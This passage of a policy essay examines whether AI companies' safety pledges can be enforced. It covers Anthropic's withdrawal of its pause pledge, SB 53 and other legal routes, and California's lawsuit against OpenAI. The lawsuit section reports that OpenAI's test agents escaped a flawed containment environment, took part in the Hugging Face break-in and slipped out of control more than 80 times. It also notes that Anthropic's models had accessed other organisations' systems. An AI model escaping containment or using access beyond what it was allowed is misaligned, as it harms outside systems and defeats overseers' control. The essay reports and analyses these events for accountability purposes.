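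Anthropic says the two documents have different purposes. It wants the Responsible Scaling Policy to concentrate on the worst risks, which it defines more loosely than the law does, and it deals with legal obligations elsewhere. A better argument for the arrangement is that a company would promise much less in a voluntary policy if every sentence in it could lead to a fine.

OpenAI risked a legal dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex because it allegedly broke the framework that the law required it to follow. Anthropic would face less legal risk if it departed from its voluntary policy in the same way.

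But the separate document probably made little difference to the withdrawal of the pause pledge. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 lets a company change its plan as needed, so long as it does not violate the plan or lie about it. Anthropic could therefore have dropped the pledge even from a document filed under the law. Anthropic broke no promise by using a separate framework, but doing so left its promises weaker than its support for the law had suggested.

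### The defence of the withdrawal

Anthropic mainly argues that a company that paused alone would leave the lead to less careful rivals and lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

The old escape clause already dealt with much of this problem, so the argument does not fully explain why Anthropic removed the pledge. Williams and Freund point out that to use the clause, Anthropic would have had to argue that it was adding little to the danger, and would have been tempted to do so even when this was false. They think the company was better off dropping the pledge openly than keeping it and then finding a way around it.

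Anthropic was also under growing pressure to find that its models had not crossed the old thresholds. On 10 February, two weeks before the change, it announced that its latest model could not replace a junior researcher, but that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule this out with confidence. Crossing that threshold would not in itself have required a pause, because the necessary security was already in place. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said the company's leaders thought their models might well cross the next thresholds within two years. He believed protecting the models against state-backed thieves by then would require a pause, possibly of several years, or something just as drastic.

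The last argument is that amending the policy was more honest than reinterpreting it. Anthropic considered defining its higher safety levels so that it could meet them easily, and rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Outsiders might never have noticed such a reinterpretation, but they could see from the amendment what Anthropic had given up.

Karnofsky goes further and argues that the new policy is better for safety, even leaving competition aside. In his view, nobody in 2023 knew enough to write good binding rules for the AI of 2026, and a bad rule diverts people from more useful work. This argument is persuasive for detailed safeguards, but less so for the general principle of not building a model whose risks the company considers unacceptable, which does not go out of date in the same way.

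### What people were led to believe

The strongest criticism of Anthropic concerns what its staff told people. Oliver Habryka says that when he asked about the company's supposed promise not to push the frontier, employees replied that it had been vague, but that the scaling policy was an explicit commitment he should hold the company to. He says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast", like Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him up so that he could not follow the Sirens.

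When a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior employee, replied in writing that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read it. Hubinger now says he meant that the policy set clear conditions, not that Anthropic would never change them. That is a fair reading of his words, but few people who read such a firm defense would have guessed that the company might remove the conditions.

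Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. He also says he has seen surprisingly few specific accounts of who promised what, and who made important decisions because of those promises. Habryka agrees that Karnofsky himself was always clear about the policy's limits.

Some parts of the dispute turn on the text and others on what people heard.

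| Question | What would settle it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Could Anthropic change the policy? | The text | Yes, if the board approved and the company published the new version first |
| Did the pledge depend on rivals? | The text | Yes, through the escape clause |
| Did Anthropic withdraw it before it had to pause? | The text, dates and internal test results | Apparently, though outsiders cannot see all the results |
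| Did staff describe it as binding? | Messages and witnesses | Habryka says so, and Hubinger's reply gives him some support |
| Did people make important decisions because of it? | Their own accounts, preferably with dates | Critics say so, but Karnofsky has seen few details |

The written pledge counts as amended. Anthropic followed its own procedure, and wrote in the new version that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others raced ahead, had "not yet arisen". To show that Anthropic broke the written pledge, a critic would need to show that a pause was already due.

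The spoken assurances should be judged separately. If an employee said that the policy would stop Anthropic from continuing even when its leaders wanted to, that assurance turned out to be false. We cannot tell whether the company itself made such a promise without seeing more of the conversations. But it is responsible for leaving a misleading impression in place, as Karnofsky concedes.

Habryka's deeper objection is that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. This goes too far, because a public promise that is embarrassing to withdraw still has some force, and this one pushed Anthropic to build better safeguards. But his objection is a good reason not to call such a promise binding. A company could avoid the problem by promising a notice period. If Anthropic had promised to announce any weakening six months in advance, people who relied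 on the pledge would have had time to object or change their plans.

### Changes up to December 2026

Anthropic has revised the policy several times since February. In version 3.1, in April, it clarified that it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it. This clarification states a freedom that every company has and does not commit Anthropic to pausing.

The same version explained that doubling the rate of progress meant progress in AI's overall capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. This narrower reading does quite well on the first question for reinterpretations. Anthropic published it seven months before METR estimated that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, so it was not an improvised response to that finding. (METR's comparison also has a different starting point from the policy's, which is the average pace from 2018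 to 2024.)

Version 3.2, later in April, slightly strengthened outside oversight by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July.

News reports differ about what Anthropic delayed on 30 November. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports a pause in the general release of new advanced models, while WPXI reports a delay to the start of training. These are separate indicators because a company could delay training and still release models it had already trained.

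Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to work on safety and security, having already moved dozens. The delay could last longer if the company is not satisfied by January.

This delay does not restore the old pledge. Anthropic chose it voluntarily and has no obligation to delay the model after that. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable". He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. This is also a safety pledge, but it sets no threshold or test and leaves Anthropic as the only judge, so outsiders could not show that the company had broken it.

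Amodei wants something like the old rule to return as a law. According to WPXI, he proposes blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security. This is consistent with Anthropic's main defence, since a law would also bind its rivals. If Congress takes up such a bill, outsiders can test that defence by checking whether Anthropic supports thresholds strict enough to stop its own next model.

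## Make the finding count

Breaking a safety pledge is not illegal in itself, because a pledge is not a contract with the public. But a pledge can gain legal force in several ways, and anyone who has shown that a company broke its pledge should know which one applies.

| Route | Who can act | What they must show | What the company risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's attorney general | The company did not publish its safety framework, did not follow it, or made a materially false statement about it | Up to $1 million per violation |
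| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The state's attorney general | The company failed to publish or report what the law requires, or made false statements | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| Consumer protection law | State attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and some private plaintiffs | A statement was likely to mislead people about something that matters to them | Court orders, repayment and, in many states, a fine per violation |
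| Conditions on OpenAI's restructuring | The attorneys general of California and Delaware | OpenAI broke a condition it had accepted | Court orders |
| Securities law | Investors and the federal securities regulator | The company misled investors about something important | Investors' losses, fines |

SB 53 comes closest to enforcing the pledge itself. The state can act against a large developer that departs from its published framework without proving that the departure was intentional or hurt anyone. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

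The fine is small for companies of this size. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so the company takes in $1 million about every eight minutes.

New York's law is similar, but developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The New York law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers, a trade publication.

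### False statements and changed minds

Consumer protection law is older and broader. The FTC has long treated a broken privacy policy as deception, even when no law required the company to have one. Facebook settled such a case in 2012 by accepting an FTC order and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated the order.

Deception law treats statements about the present differently from promises about the future. If a company says that it monitors its models around the clock and it doesn't, the statement is false when it is published. If the company promises to monitor next year's models and then changes its mind, it has not necessarily deceived anyone. A plaintiff would usually have to show that the company never meant to keep the promise, or kept advertising it after dropping it. Anthropic's withdrawn pledge to pause is therefore a poor basis for a deception suit, because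 the company announced the withdrawal.

California also requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the deception, and people who simply trusted a pledge usually have not.

### Conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a charity, and in 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed its plan to restructure. That gave them unusual power over its promises. They wrote to the company that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI’s charitable mission" and that their offices would enforce it, according to Value the Markets' *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety*.

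They let the restructuring go ahead that October, with conditions. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, announced that the non-profit's safety committee would keep the power to halt a model's release. On safety questions, the directors of the business would have to consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits.

These conditions are firmer than most pledges, because OpenAI can't drop them just by publishing a new policy. But they give the committee a power and don't define when it must use it, and the public can't enforce them. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition has asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to examine whether OpenAI's non-profit is keeping its commitments, according to the Economic Security Project.

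### Vague optimism as a defence

Companies accused of deception often reply that their words were puffery, meaning praise or optimism so vague that no reasonable person would rely on it. "We care deeply about safety" is puffery, but "We test every model for four weeks before release" is not, because evidence could prove it false.

Two cases against other companies show the difference. Hewlett-Packard had advertised its high ethical standards before its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 over breaches of its code of conduct. Shareholders sued, but a federal appeals court ruled against them in 2017 because it regarded the code as aspirations, not a claim that everyone followed it. Massey Energy, a coal company, had given investors figures on its accident rate as well as general assurances about safety. After an explosion killed 29 of its miners in 2010, shareholders sued. A federal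 judge refused to dismiss their suit, and the case was later settled for $265 million.

The defence has a sensible purpose, since companies could hardly speak in public if every hopeful statement led to a lawsuit, but it also rewards vague drafting. Amazon's promise of "appropriate safeguards" would be hard to attack as deceptive, while xAI's more useful promise, a limit of 50 percent on a test of dishonesty, would be much easier to attack.

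### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* mixes accusations about what OpenAI said with those about what it did, and the two kinds need different evidence.

| Subject | What California alleges | What the court would have to decide |
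|---|---|---|
| Public statements | OpenAI assured people that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in environments strong enough to contain them | Whether OpenAI said this, and whether it was likely to mislead people |
| Conduct | OpenAI removed protections from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and missed signs that they had escaped | Whether this was unlawful or unfair, whatever OpenAI had promised |
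| Public nuisance | Unsafe testing endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet | Whether the harm outweighs the social value of the tests |

Only the first row depends on a pledge. California could lose on the claims about statements and still win on the claims about conduct, or the reverse. The caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

The allegation about statements looks fairly strong if OpenAI's words were as definite as the state's paraphrase in the table, though a company's lawyers will look for qualifications in the original. Constant oversight is a factual claim, and OpenAI has accepted that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.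 "Appropriate safeguards", another assurance the state attributes to OpenAI, is much closer to puffery.

California also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. The lawsuit could help a great deal in checking pledges, because a court can force a company to hand over records that no reporter or evaluator could demand. The state complains that OpenAI has so far answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

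OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singled the company out over a problem that every major laboratory has found. He also said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and would keep working with Bonta's office, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That other companies had similar accidents may help OpenAI defend its conduct, but it does not answer the charge that OpenAI described its own testing falsely.

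The state wants court orders, repayment of any improper profits and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000. If the court instead counted every misleading assurance that reached a customer, the penalty could be far higher. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, calculated by counting individual communications.

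No court has ruled on any of this, and IBTimes UK notes that the 80 incidents were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

### Other suits and inquiries

Fifteen other attorneys general had sent Sam Altman a warning letter on 3 August (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They wrote that OpenAI "may have violated" state and federal law, including consumer protection statutes, but did not identify a false statement or a broken pledge. They asked the company to preserve eleven kinds of records, including its policies for testing models safely and any staff complaints about safeguards. Destroying records after such a warning risks penalties in a later case, so the letter may help people who check OpenAI's pledges even if none of the fifteen states sues over the break-in.

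The attorneys general also told OpenAI to stop internal tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them responsibly. But in 2023, OpenAI and other companies had promised the White House that they would look for such dangerous abilities. OpenAI could do both by testing in a secure environment, but if it just stopped the tests, it would comply with the attorneys general and neglect its pledge.

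Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally on 1 June, before the break-in. The suit's ten counts, which mainly concern harm to ChatGPT's users, include deceptive practices and fraudulent misrepresentation, and the state seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). One news site, Tokenfeed, reports in *Florida sues OpenAI for building something that works too well* that Florida also accuses OpenAI of breaking its 20 percent computing pledge. If so, the case could reveal the company's private computing figures.

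On 12 November four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI's parent, SpaceX, under the same unfair competition law as Bonta. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings, such as Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". The plaintiffs largely accept these warnings and argue that nobody should keep building something so dangerous. Their case is mainly about conduct, so it would not establish whether any company kept a particular promise.

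The FTC confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, and Axios reported that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. A subpoena is a demand for evidence, not a finding that either company deceived anyone.

### What Anthropic told investors

When a company first sells shares to the public, investors can sue over a materially false statement in its offering documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For later statements, they generally have to show that the company deceived them deliberately or recklessly and that this caused them a loss. Lawyers therefore check every sentence of the offering documents, which makes the documents a good place to learn what a company is unwilling to guarantee.

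Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, is 335 pages long, and 93 of them describe risks. SpaceX spent 38 pages on its risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warned that AI could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Its safety policy explains how the company intends to prevent this. The filing does not contradict the policy, but in it Anthropic tells investors not to count on the policy succeeding.

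thezvi's close reading found that Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators but treated slowing down as something the whole industry had to do together. He thought it played down its willingness to pay for safety. On that reading, the six-week delay Anthropic announced on 30 November went further than its investors had reason to expect.

Long lists of risks also protect the company, because investors who were warned will find it hard to claim they were deceived. But in 2021 a federal appeals court allowed a suit against Google's parent, Alphabet, to go ahead because the company had allegedly presented a security problem as a possibility when it already knew of one. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warned that its models could gain access to other organisations' systems. Its models had already done so, but Anthropic had disclosed those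 break-ins publicly, so a claim that it hid them would be weak.

Liability after the event can't deter a company from every risk, because the threat of larger damages has less effect on a company that could never pay for the harm it causes. In an amendment to the filing, quoted in the non-profits' complaint, Anthropic said that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

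### Customers, recruits, investors and rivals

Outsiders can penalise a company without going to court, and experiments suggest that they react badly to hypocrisy. In *Corporate Hypocrisy* (2009), the marketing researchers Wagner, Lutz and Weitz had people read a fictional company's statement about its social responsibility and a report of conduct that contradicted it. Participants then rated how hypocritical the company was and how favourably they viewed it.

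In the first experiment, participants saw more hypocrisy when the company announced its standards before the bad news than when it announced them afterwards. In the second, the researchers also varied how concrete the statement was. A company that had spoken first seemed less hypocritical if its statement was abstract. In the third, the company prepared people for the criticism by mentioning it in mild form beforehand, and this made the company seem less hypocritical whether its statement or the bad news came first.

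These judgements are about an invented company and come from people with nothing at stake. Disapproval does not always change what people buy, and there is little sign that it has in AI. Claude became more popular in the days after Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, though the company's stand against the Pentagon helped. Anthropic's revenue was 45 percent higher in the third quarter than in the second. thezvi considered that growth disappointing, but blamed rivals' better models and complaints about data retention, and did not mention the pledge. Some customers may have left because of the withdrawal without noticeably affecting such large totals.

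A better option for a business customer than leaving is to write the pledge into its contract. The contract could, for instance, require the developer to follow its published safety framework and give notice before weakening it, and let the customer cancel if the developer does weaken it. This makes the pledge legally binding, at least towards that customer. Few buyers could negotiate this alone, but governments and large banks probably could.

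There is better evidence that a company can lose safety researchers to a competitor when it breaks a promise to them. Jan Leike, whose team at OpenAI had been short of the computing power it was promised, joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning. But Leike said he left over wider disagreements about OpenAI's priorities, and OpenAI had no visible trouble recruiting engineers for other work.

Investors have little reason to punish a company for breaking a safety pledge unless the breach leads to an accident, a lawsuit or a new law. Rivals could advertise their own better records or exclude the company from joint work on safety, but they also gain if everyone's promises become weaker.

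### When punishment makes promises vaguer

Courts and the public treat a company more harshly for breaking a specific promise than for breaking a vague one. A company that notices this may stop making specific promises, which would leave outsiders with less to check.

A harsher penalty for breaking a specific pledge can lead a company to make a vague one instead. Suppose a specific pledge is worth 100 to a company in goodwill and a vague one 70, and nobody can ever prove that the company broke the vague one. The company thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it will have to break the specific pledge and be caught. If the penalty is 100, the specific pledge is worth 100 − 0.2 × 100, or 80, so the company makes it. If the penalty is 200, the specific pledge is worth only 60, so the company chooses the vague one. Once the penalty exceeds 150, the company no longer makes the specific pledge,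 and raising the penalty further cannot make the company keep it.

Frank warnings carry a similar risk. The non-profits' complaint uses executives' own admissions about danger as evidence against them, so a cautious lawyer would advise other executives to admit less.

One answer is for the law to set minimum content, so that companies cannot keep their pledges vague. SB 53 does some of this by listing subjects that a framework must cover, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, security for model weights and the use of outside assessors. Anthropic's California framework accordingly describes tiers of capability and the company's approach to each risk. But the law lets each company set its own thresholds and choose its own safeguards, so a framework can cover every subject and still require little of the company. Legislators could require a number, a deadline or a named decision-maker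 where one makes sense. If they also specified the safeguards, the rules could be out of date within a year.

Another is to require companies to give notice before they amend their frameworks. SB 53 gives a company 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and its reasons, so outsiders may learn that the company has dropped a safeguard only after it has released a model without it. A notice requirement should cover only changes that weaken a framework, so that it doesn't delay new safeguards, and it would need an exception for emergencies.

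The third proposal is to treat openly explained changes more mildly. Suppose the company in the example can amend its pledge at a cost of 50 instead of being caught in a breach at a cost of 200. The expected cost falls from 40 to 10 and the specific pledge is worth 90, so the company makes it again. The third hypocrisy experiment suggests that the public may accept this too, if the company warned people early that it might fall short.

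Treating open amendments mildly also has a drawback, because a company will amend any pledge that costs it more than 50 to keep. Mild treatment works best when combined with a notice requirement, so that a company can't rewrite its policy the evening before a launch and ask for credit for honesty. A reasonable scale would reserve the heaviest penalties for false statements about what a company is doing now, which an honest company can avoid by checking its facts. Secret breaches would come next. A company that amends a pledge openly, with notice and checkable reasons, would lose some trust but not be fined.
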